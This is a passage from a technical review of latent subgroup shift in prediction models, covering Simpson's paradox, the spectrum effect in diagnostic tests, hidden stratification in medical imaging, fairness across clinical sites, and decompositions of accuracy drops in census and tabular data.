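The formula is correct, and for a raised marker in the worked example it gives 0.278. But the error can be zero even when $p(X) \neq q(X)$ and $p(U) \neq q(U)$, contrary to the claim that accompanies the formula in the 2022 preprint by Alabdulmohsin and colleagues. The square bracket equals $1 - q(u \mid x)/p(u \mid x)$. It is positive for subgroups that have become rarer among patients with features $x$ and negative for those that have become more common, and its average over source patients with those features is always zero. Whether the whole sum is zero depends on how the label probability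 varies with the bracket across subgroups. In the example with subgroups A, B and C, both $p(X)$ and $p(U)$ change and the error is zero.

One of the preprint's assumptions, *faithfulness*, excludes some of the exceptions. It means that variables are independent only where the causal graph requires it. The graph has an arrow from the subgroup to the label, so faithfulness rules out a label that is independent of the subgroup given the features. It also rules out features that always reveal the subgroup, because the subgroup would then add no information about the label once the features are known. However, either exception can still hold for some values of $X$ but not others, and faithfulness does not prevent cancellation.

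For label shift, the error before squaring is

$$\frac{p(x)}{q(x)} \sum_u \left[\frac{q(Y)}{p(Y)} - \frac{q(u)}{p(u)}\right] p(u \mid x)\,p(Y \mid x, u),$$

and the preprint states that it is non-zero so long as $q(Y)/p(Y)$ differs from $q(u)/p(u)$ for every subgroup. The accompanying proof shows that the brackets cannot all be zero if the prevalences have changed. That is true, but brackets with opposite signs can still add up to nothing.

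Genuine label shift is a counterexample. In the earlier example of people who have and have not been near an infected person, suppose the exposed share rises from 10 to 50 per cent. If 20 per cent of exposed people and 1 per cent of the others get pneumonia, its frequency rises by a factor of 3.6. The exposed share rises by a factor of 5 and the unexposed share falls to 0.56 of its earlier value, so the condition holds for both subgroups. Yet the label-shift correction is exactly right. Faithfulness excludes this case, but swapping the marker and the disease in the example with A, B and C gives a counterexample that faithfulness allows.

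The label-shift formula is also unreliable in practice for judging the size of the error, because it contains the ratio $q(Y)/p(Y)$, which the hospital has to estimate by a method that itself assumes label shift. In the worked example, the true ratio for the disease is 1.06 and the estimate is 2.08. The formula gives an error of 0.52 for a raised marker when it uses the estimate. It gives 0.09 with the true ratio, but only because it does not rescale the probabilities of disease and no disease, which then add up to 0.68 instead of 1.

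In the published 2023 version, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues keep both formulas but drop the two conditions. They still say that a model fitted under the covariate shift assumption would "always" have an error, which is too strong for the same reasons. Later in both versions, they acknowledge two of the exceptions when they explain that the simulation must avoid features from which the subgroup or the label could be perfectly reconstructed.

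### Simpson's paradox

Statisticians have known for more than a century that an average over subgroups can mislead. In *Simpson's paradox*, an association that holds in every subgroup disappears or reverses in the population as a whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) illustrates it with numbers that Edward Simpson published in 1951. The success rate is higher with treatment than without it among men (8 of 13 against 4 of 7, or about 62 against 57 per cent) and among women (12 of 27 against 2 of 5, or about 44 against 40 per cent). For men and women combined, it is 50 per cent with or without treatment.

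The explanation is the same weighted average as before. Men recover more often than women, and they make up 13 of the 40 treated patients but 7 of the 12 untreated ones. So the average for treated patients puts more weight on women, who recover less often. *Simpson's Paradox and Collapsibility* (Vellaisamy, 2014) credits this explanation to Colin Blyth.

Simpson's example can illustrate latent subgroup shift, with treatment as the feature, recovery as the label and sex as the hidden subgroup. In the original population, treatment alone does not help a model predict recovery. If 80 per cent of the patients were men, and each sex kept its own treatment and recovery rates, about 57 per cent of treated patients would recover, compared with about 55 per cent of untreated patients. Treatment would then help predict recovery, even though nothing had changed within either sex.

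Mixing subgroups can also create an association that no subgroup has. In the encyclopedia's example, people who sleep in their clothes are more likely to wake up with a headache, but not among people who drank the same amount. Sleeping in one's clothes therefore predicts headaches only where drinking varies, and would not predict them in a population that never drinks.

Latent subgroup shift can occur under weaker conditions than Simpson's paradox. Simpson's paradox compares different values of $X$ within one population, so the mix of subgroups, $p(u \mid x)$, must differ between those values. *Can you Trust the Trend* (2018) derives this necessary condition and a second one, that the expected label must depend on the subgroup once the feature is known. Latent subgroup shift compares the same $x$ in two populations, where the mix differs because the subgroups' prevalences differ between the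 populations, even if the feature is unrelated to the subgroup.

Vellaisamy reports a result by Myra Samuels that, for one standard definition of association, a reversal is impossible if the subgroup is independent of the feature, independent of the label, independent of the label given the feature, or independent of the feature given the label. The third condition produces covariate shift, and the fourth produces label shift. The first two prevent a reversal within a population but do not keep $p(Y \mid X)$ the same between populations. In the variant of the worked example above, the marker is independent of the group, but the risk for a raised marker still falls from 0.70 to 0.40.

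In the worked example, a raised marker goes with lower risk in group 1 and higher risk in the other group, so this isn't a case of Simpson's paradox. The overall direction depends on which group dominates. If group 1 made up more than about 87 per cent of the target, a raised marker would go with a lower risk overall than a normal one, and the source model would rank patients in the wrong order.

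Full reversals seem to be uncommon. The encyclopedia cites simulations by Pavlides and Perlman in which at most about 3 per cent of randomly generated tables show one, but notes that the figure's practical value depends on whether real data resemble those tables. Even if reversals are uncommon, latent subgroup shift may not be, because predicted probabilities can be badly wrong without any association changing sign.

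The mix of subgroups in a population can reverse a comparison, as it did in early Covid-19 data. von Kügelgen, Gresele and Schölkopf (2020), in *Simpson's paradox in Covid-19 case fatality rates*, compared the share of confirmed cases that were fatal in China and Italy, using Italian figures from 9 March 2020. Italy's share was lower in every age group but higher overall, because more of its confirmed cases were in elderly people.

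*Resolution of Simpson's paradox via the common cause principle* (2024) gives death rates for patients aged 60 and over. In China, 5.07 per cent of those aged 60 to 79 died, as did 15.0 per cent of those aged 80 or more. In Italy the figures were 4.90 and 13.5 per cent. But the older group made up 10 per cent of these cases in China and 31 per cent in Italy, so the overall rates were 6.1 and 7.6 per cent. With China's rates within each age group and Italy's mix of ages, the overall rate would have been 8.2 per cent. The change in mixture alone would have raised the rate by about two percentage points, and Italy's lower rates within each age group offset part of that increase. This is not a pure latent subgroup shift, because the rates within age groups differed and the countries recorded age. However, a model trained on the Chinese cases without their ages could not have predicted the rise.

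Much of the literature on Simpson's paradox is about whether to believe the combined table or the separate ones. Vellaisamy cites Lindley and Novick's argument that no statistical criterion can settle this, and many writers look to causal assumptions instead. The two papers on Covid-19 are partly about this kind of question, since they use the figures to learn about the countries and not just to make predictions. Prediction is simpler because, for a patient whose subgroup nobody knows, the combined figure is the right forecast in the population that produced it. It goes wrong when someone applies it to a population with a different mix of subgroups.

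### Why more source data does not help

Under the covariate shift assumption, a developer whose model does poorly on a type of patient that is rare in the source can often fix the problem with more source data. More source data does not fix the error that latent subgroup shift causes in an uncorrected model, because that error does not come from a shortage of data.

In the worked example, 1,000 source patients include about 360 with a raised marker, and a 95 per cent confidence interval for their risk runs from about 0.58 to 0.68. With 100,000 patients, the interval narrows to about 0.628 to 0.638. The extra data makes the estimate of the source risk more precise, but the true risk for the hospital's own patients with a raised marker is 0.356. A more flexible model doesn't help either, since at best it reproduces the source's $p(Y \mid X)$ exactly. Testing the model on held-out source patients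 doesn't reveal the problem, because 63 per cent of those with a raised marker will have the disease, as the model predicts.

The same is true of regression with a continuous outcome. *Learning When the Concept Shifts* (2024) assumes that an unobserved variable influences both the features and the outcome, and that its distribution differs between environments. According to the paper, this makes the ordinary least-squares fit biased and unreliable in a new environment.

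Pooling data from several populations can make the problem worse if the model is not given each record's population. Reddy and colleagues simulated environments that differed in the mean of a hidden variable. The outcome increased with the feature within every environment, but a linear regression on the pooled data gave a negative slope. Three methods designed to generalise to new environments gave similar results.

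Adding variables worked better than adding records. When Reddy and colleagues added summary statistics of the feature in each environment, such as its mean and quantiles, the regression recovered the correct direction. Adding a variable that carried information about the hidden one further improved the regression's predictions in new environments. Extra variables can help because the weights $p(u \mid x)$ in the decomposition depend less on how common each subgroup is when the recorded variables reveal more about the subgroup.

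## Hidden patient groups in medicine

Doctors encountered hidden subgroups long before hospitals used machine learning. A diagnostic test is a simple predictive model, with the test result as the feature $X$ and the disease as the label $Y$. Its *sensitivity* is the share of people with the disease who test positive, and its *specificity* is the share of people without the disease who test negative. Both are determined by $p(X \mid Y)$. Many doctors treat them as fixed properties of the test and adjust only for how common the disease is among their own patients, which assumes label shift.

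### The spectrum effect

In 1978, Ransohoff and Feinstein warned that a study can make a test look better than it is if its patients cover too narrow a range. When the sick patients are all severely ill and the others have no similar symptoms, even a poor test can tell them apart. Their two examples, carcinoembryonic antigen (a blood marker of cancer) and the nitro-blue tetrazolium test for bacterial infection, both caused early optimism and later disappointment. Ransohoff and Feinstein added that a study can also overrate a test if the person reading the test knows the diagnosis, or the person making the diagnosis knows the test result. So when a test performs worse in a new clinic, a different mix of patients is not necessarily the reason.

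Variation in a test's performance between groups of patients is now called the *spectrum effect*. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain it with a hypothetical family doctor who wants to test patients with respiratory symptoms for bacterial infection, which about 10 per cent of them have. A first report compared 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 people from an orthopaedic clinic, and put both sensitivity and specificity at 97 per cent. With these figures, a positive result means a 78 per cent chance of infection. A second report tested the general population and found a sensitivity of 72 per cent and a specificity of 92 per cent, which lowers the chance to 50 per cent. The first calculation is wrong, even though it uses the right disease frequency, because it takes $p(X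 \mid Y)$ from a hospital where the two groups were easy to tell apart.

Sensitivity is an average over the subgroups of people who have the disease, and specificity is an average over the subgroups of people who don't. In the blood marker example, the marker is raised in 0.774 of the cases in group 0 and 0.529 of those in group 1. It is normal in 0.913 of the healthy people in group 0 and 0.364 of those in group 1. These rates are the same in the source and target populations. But most source patients belong to group 0 and most target patients to group 1, so the overall sensitivity falls from 0.722 to 0.575 and the specificity from 0.807 to 0.477.

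Usher-Smith and colleagues simulate a continuous version of the same effect. In the simulation, people have diabetes if their true blood glucose is at least 7.0 mmol/L, and the test measures glucose with some error. Most of the people it misclassifies are close to the threshold. As the population's average glucose moves up or down, sensitivity and specificity vary by about 30 percentage points, although neither the measurement error nor the definition of the disease changes. This is a latent shift with the true glucose level as a continuous $U$. Sensitivity and specificity also depend on the shape of the glucose distribution. With 20 per cent of people ill, they are 85 and 95 per cent if glucose levels form a single hump, but 98 and 99 per cent if sick and healthy people form two separate humps.

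Real tests show similar variation. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a study of an exercise test for coronary artery disease. A positive result multiplied the odds of disease by 17.0 in patients with a systolic blood pressure of 100 to 140 mm Hg, but by only 3.8 in patients with higher pressure. If a patient had a 30 per cent chance of disease before the test, a positive result would raise it to 88 per cent in the first group and 62 per cent in the second.

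A review of 23 meta-analyses, each of a different test, covered 416 studies in total. For each test, the reviewers modelled how sensitivity and specificity varied with the frequency of the disease. The association was statistically significant for 8 tests. On average, specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each point increase in disease frequency, while sensitivity had no consistent trend. Between the studies with the lowest and highest disease frequency, sensitivity or specificity changed by 0 to 40 points. For CT scans that look for blood clots in the lungs, the estimated specificity was 97 per cent where 25 per cent of patients had a clot and 58 per cent where 82 per cent did.

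Cochrane reviews of diagnostic tests show a clearer pattern. Across 6,909 studies, sensitivity tended to be higher and specificity lower where the disease was more common. Hidden subgroups could explain this, because a specialist clinic sees more severe disease and also more patients without the disease whose complaints resemble it. But a lower threshold for calling a result positive would have the same effect, and a radiologist who expects to find disease may well apply one. The pattern also holds for blood tests, where the reader's expectations should matter less, so those expectations are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Errors in the reference test, which is supposed to establish the true diagnosis, could also contribute. Knowing how common the disease is isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

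### Hidden stratification

Machine learning researchers found the same problem in medical images. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) named it *hidden stratification* in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. A single label such as "lung cancer" covers solid and subsolid tumours, in the centre of the lung or at its edge. The paper describes three ways to look for such subsets and reports performance differences of up to 20 per cent on clinically important ones.

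In *schema completion*, an expert lists the subclasses in advance and labels the test images accordingly. A radiologist did this for 643 hip fractures in pelvic X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital. A model built by an earlier team had an AUROC of 0.994 and found 98.1 per cent of the fractures, but its sensitivity depended on where the bone had broken.

| Location of fracture | Fractures | Sensitivity |
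|---|---|---|
| Subcapital | 169 | 0.987 |
| Cervical | 81 | 0.911 |
| Pertrochanteric | 319 | 0.997 |
| Subtrochanteric | 29 | 0.957 |
| All fractures | 643 | 0.981 |

The four locations account for 598 of the fractures. The model also missed about a tenth of the 38 fractures that the radiologist classed as subtle.

These figures show how uneven performance at one hospital can become a lower average at another. Cervical fractures make up about 13.5 per cent of those with a listed location. Suppose they make up half at a second hospital, and the other locations keep the same proportions to one another. Sensitivity there would be halfway between 0.911 for cervical fractures and 0.991 for the rest, or about 0.951. The fall of 0.03 is the 36.5-percentage-point increase in the share of cervical fractures times the 0.08 difference in sensitivity. The model would miss 4.9 per cent of fractures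 instead of 1.9 per cent, even though it finds each kind as reliably as before.

This forecast is rough because it is based on only about seven missed cervical fractures. Allowing for chance among those 81 patients, the model could miss from about 2 to 8 per cent of fractures at the second hospital. The forecast also assumes that cervical fractures are equally hard to see at both hospitals, which would be wrong if the second hospital's X-ray machines produced blurrier images.

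Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also applied schema completion to MURA, a collection of limb X-rays labelled "normal" or "abnormal". They trained a model on 13,942 cases and tested it on 714. Its AUROC was 0.91 overall, 0.98 for images that showed hardware and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. The labels may partly explain the low score for degenerative disease, because a radiologist who reviewed the images found that the original labels marked only 60 per cent of these cases as abnormal. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suggest that radiologists often leave out findings they consider unimportant. A hospital with different reporting habits would then have a different relation between images and labels even if its patients were the same, and the definition of latent subgroup shift excludes such a change.

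The second method, *error auditing*, starts from the model's mistakes. The dataset was CXR14, which has 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. A radiologist looked at the cases of pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) that a model had missed and noticed that many had no chest drain. A drain is the usual treatment for a pneumothorax and is easy to see on an X-ray. In the test set, 80 per cent of the pneumothorax cases had one. The model's AUROC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without.

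The patients without drains matter most, because an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal. If an emergency department used the model to find new cases, few patients would have a drain yet, so the model's AUROC should be closer to 0.77. But the published figures don't support a precise forecast. If both kinds of pneumothorax had been compared with the same set of other X-rays, the overall AUROC would be the average of 0.94 and 0.77, weighted 80 and 20 per cent, or about 0.91. The reported figure is 0.87, so the comparison images probably differed. The hidden variable, whether a patient has a drain, also depends on medical practice. Two hospitals with the same kinds of patients could have different shares of X-rays showing drains because one treats earlier or takes more follow-up X-rays.

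For the third method, *algorithmic measurement*, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues ran a standard clustering algorithm on the model's internal representation of the images. They looked for pairs of large clusters with very different error rates, and kept the pair whose centres were furthest apart. For pneumothorax, 17 per cent of the images in the high-error cluster had a drain, compared with 84 per cent in the low-error cluster, so the algorithm came close to separating images with and without drains, even though it had no labels for them. The method did not work for MURA, where degenerative disease made up 12 per cent of one cluster and 8 per cent of the other.

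These experiments show that a model's errors can depend on an unrecorded subgroup. None of them compares two hospitals, so they don't show that the subgroup's prevalence differs elsewhere.

### Searching for unrecorded groups

More recent methods try to find such groups without labels for them. Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, use an X-ray's texture rather than its medical content. They split each image into frequencies, from low ones that carry broad shapes to high ones that carry fine detail and noise, and record the strength of each to form a profile. They then group images with similarly shaped profiles and compute the model's AUROC in each group.

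Halimi and colleagues trained their models on CheXpert, a dataset from Stanford, and tested them on three datasets from elsewhere. Any division of a test set produces some variation by chance, so they also divided the images at random into groups with the same sizes and shares of positive cases. The AUROC varied more between the frequency groups than between the random ones, sometimes nearly twice as much.

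The largest differences were in images that didn't fit any large group. For each dataset and diagnosis, Halimi and colleagues pooled all clusters of fewer than ten images into one set of outliers. The model did worse on the outliers than on the whole test set in seven of the nine combinations, and better in the other two. For pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) in the NIH dataset, the AUROC was 0.645 for the outliers and 0.835 overall. Dividing the same X-rays by age, sex or beam direction produced no group below 0.824, so a hospital that checked only those variables would have missed the problem.

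The outliers may be patients with an unusual condition, but they may also differ in the scanner, its settings or the software that processed the image, since all of these affect a frequency profile. On CheXpert's own test images, the outliers did not stand out in the same way. Halimi and colleagues attribute this to the model having learned the full range of profiles in its training data. If so, some outliers in other datasets may be kinds of image that were entirely missing from the training data. That would violate overlap, and reweighting the source could not fix it. The sets of outliers may also be small, which would make their AUROC imprecise.

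Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Metadata*, start from attributes that doctors already know about, such as age, sex, camera and image quality. Their method, CAPRA, is for hospitals that lack records of these attributes for most images. It estimates each attribute from the image, then uses a small set of images with recorded attributes to measure how often the estimates are wrong and correct their probabilities. A hospital can then check the diagnostic model's errors within each estimated group.

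For photographs of the retina, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each diagnosis) varied most by age, with a gap of 18.2 percentage points between groups. For photographs of skin lesions, it varied most by the lesion's location on the body, with a gap of 50.3 points. The comparison allowed groups of as few as 20 images, so chance may have inflated the largest gaps. On the retinal data, recording attributes for 2 to 5 per cent of the images brought most of the possible improvement.

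Li and colleagues also measured how well CAPRA's groups matched the recorded attribute with the largest gap. The agreement was 83.3 per cent for retinas and 81.7 per cent for skin, compared with 37.4 and 27.8 per cent for ExMap, a method that clusters heat maps of the regions a model relied on. ExMap did better on chest X-rays, where the attribute was the direction of the X-ray beam, with 84.2 per cent to CAPRA's 70.5. When Li and colleagues used CAPRA's groups to train new models, accuracy in the worst group improved in 14 of 15 comparisons. They also tested CAPRA on photographs from a handheld retinal camera that had played no part in training. The full method reached a balanced accuracy of 69.1 per cent and a simpler version 66.8, a difference smaller than the margin of about 3 points on each figure.

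CAPRA can only find differences along attributes that were recorded for at least a few patients. Halimi and colleagues' method doesn't need recorded attributes, but a doctor may not be able to tell what the patients in each group have in common. Neither method directly shows that the mix of patients has changed, but a hospital could use either one to track the size of each group over time. Earlier work cited by Li and colleagues suggests why this is useful. If a subgroup was present in the training data, each of its images looks ordinary on its own, so a detector of unusual images may not detect that the subgroup has become more common.

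### Fairness across clinical sites

In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) asked whether a model that performs equally well for men and women, or for young and old, still does so at another site. They compared real clinical populations and tested which distributions had changed. The team included Ibrahim Alabdulmohsin, who later led the work that defined latent subgroup shift.

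Their first model identifies skin conditions from photographs. They trained it on 12,024 cases from an American teledermatology service with 17 sites in two states, and tested it on 1,843 cases from Colombia. They counted a prediction as correct if the right condition was among the model's first three suggestions. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was 1.05 percentage points in American patients and 12.86 in Colombian patients.

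To find out what had changed, Schrouff and colleagues drew a causal graph in which age and sex influence the skin condition, and all three influence the photographs. They then tested each variable in turn. To test the conditions, for example, they weighted the records so that both countries had the same mix of ages and sexes, and checked whether the mix of conditions still differed. They needed the weighting because an older population has a different mix of skin conditions even if the risk at each age is the same.

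All three parts had shifted. The Colombian patients were older, with a median age of 44 compared with 40 for the American patients. After adjustment for age and sex, 3 of the 27 diagnostic categories differed significantly in frequency. The photographs also differed among patients with the same condition, age and sex. Among women over 65 with one common kind of benign growth, the median number of photographs per case was 3 in the American data and 5 in the Colombian, though these medians are based on only 61 and 18 cases.

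Schrouff and colleagues call this a *compound shift*, and note that such shifts often occur when an unobserved variable affects several others. One hidden subgroup with a new prevalence could change all three distributions at once, but three unrelated causes could also change them, such as an older population, different referral habits and a different way of taking photographs. The sites may also have assigned diagnoses differently. The American records included symptoms and medical history, which might have helped decide between these explanations, but the Colombian records did not.

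The second case has a more definite candidate for the hidden variable, the reason for admission, which Schrouff and colleagues describe as a main driver of all the other variables. They used intensive care records from 2001 to 2012 at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a hospital in Boston. The source was 17,641 patients from three general units (medical, surgical and trauma), and the target was 10,442 patients from two cardiac units. They trained a model on 80 per cent of the source patients to predict from the first 24 hours whether a patient would stay more than three days. The model did not have the reason for admission.

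The accuracy gap between men and women grew from 1 to 2.7 percentage points. The largest gap between age groups was about 7 points in both populations, so comparing only its size would have missed a change in which age groups the model did well on. Patients aged 45 to 64 were among those for whom the model did worst in the general units, but it did especially well for them in the cardiac units.

Age, sex, other illnesses and treatments all differed between the two kinds of unit. After adjustment for these, the tests found no significant further difference in laboratory results, vital signs or length of stay. This may be because the recorded treatments already reflected much of why patients were there, or because the tests were too weak. Schrouff and colleagues warn against reading a negative result as proof that something stays the same.

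Comparing units within one hospital makes some rival explanations less likely. For example, diagnostic coding probably differs less between two units in Boston than between two countries. But the units may follow different treatment policies, and length of stay also depends on each unit's criteria for discharging patients. It's also unclear whether overlap holds. If patients recovering from heart surgery almost never went to the general units, the source data contained too few of them to learn from.

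Correcting a model using only the source population can widen the accuracy gap in another population. Using the same data, Schrouff and colleagues adjusted the predictions so that error rates were equal across age groups in the general units. The accuracy gap fell from 7 to 0.8 percentage points there, but rose to 11.4 in the cardiac units. The adjustment relied on how errors were distributed in the general units' mix of patients, and the cardiac units' mix had a different pattern.

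### Social determinants of health

Social determinants of health are the conditions in which people live, such as income, education, housing and access to care. Many of them are plausible candidates for $U$, for the same reasons as income in the earlier example.

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, use hidden patient groups to explain why a model may perform differently in different racial and ethnic groups. These racial and ethnic groups differ in their exposure to social conditions, so their distributions of features and outcomes differ too. In the paper's causal graphs, an unobserved factor causes the features and the label, and its distribution varies between groups. Group membership itself causes neither. A recorded category such as ethnicity is then only an indirect sign of the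 hidden variable.

Adding ethnicity to a model's features corrects for the shift if the hidden factor has the same distribution within each ethnic group at both hospitals. But patients of one ethnicity may be mostly poor in one city and mostly well off in another, and then the relation between features and disease can still change within that group.

Biased data could also explain such differences. If one group has less access to diagnosis, for instance, its records will show less disease than its members have. Pfohl and colleagues point out that a model can predict biased records accurately and still be systematically wrong about patients, and that nobody can detect this from the records without knowing how the bias arose.

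Even where social conditions affect health, they may not satisfy the definition of latent subgroup shift, which requires $p(X, Y \mid U)$ to stay the same. A low income might lead to fewer doctor's visits, and so a thinner medical record, in a country where patients pay for care, but not in one where care is free. The distribution of records given income would then differ between the two countries. The many social conditions could also combine to form far more subgroups than a method for a few subgroups can handle.

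Alabdulmohsin and colleagues use two hypothetical hospitals to illustrate their problem. Tsai, Pfohl and colleagues (2024), in *Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation*, assume that an unobserved variable influences both features and labels, and develop methods for that case. Even if a method works under this assumption, income or any other social condition may not satisfy it. Schrouff and colleagues had data from real sites but could not assess changes in social determinants because those were not observed.

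### What it would take to confirm a case

To confirm a latent subgroup shift, researchers have to record the suspected subgroup in both populations, then check that its prevalence differs and that the joint distribution of features and labels within each subgroup is the same. Once they have recorded the subgroup, it is no longer latent in those data, so confirmation nearly always comes after the fact.

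In the medical imaging studies, radiologists added the missing labels for fracture locations and chest drains, but each in only one population. Schrouff and colleagues had two populations in both of their cases, but they had no record of the hidden variable in their skin data and only a clinical judgement about its role in intensive care. The exercise test comes close to having a measured subgroup, since doctors record blood pressure. The published comparison shows that the test performs differently in two groups of patients, but it does not show that two clinics have different proportions of those groups.

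There are therefore far fewer confirmed cases than plausible ones. The number confirmed also depends on which variables are easy to add later. A radiologist can check an old X-ray for a chest drain, but can't tell from it what the patient earned.

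## Hidden groups in census data, text and language models

The American census uses the same questions in every state, so researchers can train a model without one variable and then restore it to see how much it mattered. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) did this with education in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*.

### Hiding education from a model

Cai and colleagues trained a model on 2018 data from West Virginia to predict whether a person has a job, and then tested it in Maryland. Marylanders tend to have more education than West Virginians, and education affects employment. Education was not among the model's features, so it served as the hidden subgroup $U$. The model was right for 70 per cent of people in West Virginia and 61 per cent in Maryland.

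A drop like this can have two causes. Maryland may have more people whose employment is hard to predict, or people with the same recorded features may have different chances of employment in the two states. To separate them, Cai and colleagues compare the model's error for people with the same features. Let $R_p(x)$ be its average error among source people with features $x$, and $R_q(x)$ its average error among target people with those features. The comparison only makes sense for features that occur in both populations, so they define a *shared distribution*,

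$$s(x) \propto \frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x) + q(x)},$$

which is large only where both populations have many people. The drop in performance then splits into three parts:

$$\mathrm{E}_q[R_q] - \mathrm{E}_p[R_p] = \big(\mathrm{E}_s[R_p] - \mathrm{E}_p[R_p]\big) + \mathrm{E}_s[R_q - R_p] + \big(\mathrm{E}_q[R_q] - \mathrm{E}_s[R_q]\big).$$

The subscript on each E shows which distribution of features the average uses. The middle part keeps this distribution fixed and changes only the relation between features and label, so it measures the damage from a change in $p(Y \mid X)$. The other two parts measure the damage from a change in $p(X)$. One is large if the kinds of people who were already hard to predict in the source are more common in the target, and the other if the model does badly on people who are common in the target but rare or absent in the source.

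Cai and colleagues can't sample directly from the shared distribution, so they reweight the records they have from the two populations. They train a second classifier to predict which population each record came from. With equal-sized samples from both populations, a source record's weight is proportional to the classifier's probability that it came from the target, and a target record's weight is proportional to the probability that it came from the source. The method needs labels from the target, but only enough to test a model, which takes far fewer than training one.

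The blood marker example is a pure latent subgroup shift. If the hospital predicts disease whenever the marker is raised, it is right for 78 per cent of source patients and 51 per cent of target patients. The method attributes 21.9 points of this 27-point drop to the changed relation between marker and disease, $p(Y \mid X)$, and 5.1 to the changed distribution of the marker. Both changes occur because group 1 grows from 20 to 80 per cent of patients, so the share attributed to $p(Y \mid X)$ can understate how much accuracy is lost when the proportions of hidden groups change.

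Cai and colleagues applied the method to the two states and to two other tests. In those two tests, they trained models mainly or only on people aged 25 or under and evaluated them on the general population. The figures are in percentage points.

| Training data and target | More people who were already hard to predict | Changed relation between features and label | People rare or absent in training |
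|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia to Maryland, education hidden | 0.78 | 6.29 | 1.35 |
| Only people up to 25 to all ages | 0.23 | −0.01 | 17.21 |
| Mostly people up to 25 to all ages | 2.03 | 0.27 | 5.15 |

In the West Virginia test, the changed relation accounts for about three quarters of the drop. Each figure in that row has a standard error of roughly one point, so the other two parts could be due to chance.

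When Cai and colleagues put education back into the data and fitted a new model in West Virginia, its accuracy in Maryland reached 70 per cent. Some of this gain may not come from repairing the shift, because education also helps to predict employment within West Virginia. In the blood marker example, recording the group would raise accuracy from 78 to 82.8 per cent in the source and from 51 to 70.2 per cent in the target. The relation would no longer change between source and target, but accuracy would still be 12.6 points lower in the target because group 1 is harder to predict.

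The tests with young people check that the method doesn't report a change in $p(Y \mid X)$ when there is none. Age was among the features, and the training data came from the same population as the target, so $p(Y \mid X)$ was the same by construction. When the training data contained only young people, adding people of all ages raised accuracy from 66 to 73 per cent. When it contained a few older people, reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69 to 80 per cent. If Cai and colleagues had deleted age from the features, selecting people by age would have changed $p(Y \mid X)$, and reweighting on the remaining features could not have fully corrected for the change.

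The main test uses real states with a real difference in education, but the education variable was hidden artificially. The test is therefore a good demonstration of how a missing variable can change $p(Y \mid X)$, though it doesn't show how often this happens. It also doesn't confirm a latent subgroup shift in the strict sense, since good accuracy in both states doesn't show that they share the same joint distribution of features and employment at each level of education.

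### How often the relation changes in tabular data

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) applied this decomposition to real differences between places and years in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*. They compared 22 learning methods on five tabular datasets, three from the American census and two about traffic. The table shows the seven settings they examined most closely. The last column gives $R^2$, which measures how well a straight line predicts a model's accuracy in the target from its accuracy in the source, where 1 is a perfect fit.

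| Prediction and shift | Drop in points | Share from changed relation | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Moved home in the past year, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi ride over 30 minutes, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Severe road accident, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
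| Public health insurance, New York State, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income above $50,000, younger to older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

The first six shifts are natural. Liu and colleagues built the last one by drawing mostly young people for the source and mostly older people for the target, because changes in $p(X)$ dominated in so few of the natural shifts.

They also looked at 169 pairs of populations between which accuracy fell by more than 8 points. The drop came mainly from a changed relation in 80 per cent of these pairs, according to the introduction to their paper, though a later section gives 87.2 per cent. Neither figure shows how common such changes are among all pairs of populations, because they left out pairs with smaller drops.

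*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023; last revised August 2025) is a later version of the same study. It covers eight datasets and 172 pairs, and changes in $p(Y \mid X)$ are still the most common kind of shift.

Differences between recorded groups were much milder. In five popular datasets, Liu and colleagues trained a model on the largest group by sex and race, such as white men, and tested it on the smallest, such as non-white women. The model did nearly as well as one trained on the smallest group. A benchmark that tests only shifts between recorded demographic groups may therefore give little idea of how well a model will work in another state.

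The $R^2$ column matters for choosing a model. When the relation stays the same, the model that does best in the source usually does best in the target too, but source performance is a much weaker guide when the relation changes. By contrast, *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) reports a strong linear trend between source and target accuracy on another collection of tabular tests. The choice of data may explain the disagreement, because Liu and colleagues deliberately selected targets with a wide range of changes in $p(Y \mid X)$.

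Knowing where the relation changes can suggest which variable is missing. Liu and colleagues fitted one model to California and another to Puerto Rico, giving most weight to people with features common in both. They then used a small decision tree to find the people for whom the two models' predictions differed most. These were college graduates in fields such as management, business and education. They reasoned that these jobs depend on communication, and that a model fitted to mostly English-speaking California might make poor predictions for such graduates in mostly Spanish-speaking Puerto Rico. They added each person's English proficiency from the census to the features, and the drop in accuracy shrank from 10.3 to 2.1 points.

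This is the closest the study comes to identifying a natural hidden subgroup, but the evidence is indirect. English proficiency could improve the predictions even if the relation between people's features and income at each level of proficiency differed between the two places. Suppose Californians who speak little English earn less than others with the same qualifications, while most Puerto Ricans earn less because local wages are low. A model trained on Californians, with proficiency as an input, would then correctly predict lower incomes in Puerto Rico, but for the wrong reason. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to compare the incomes of people with the same features and English proficiency in both places.

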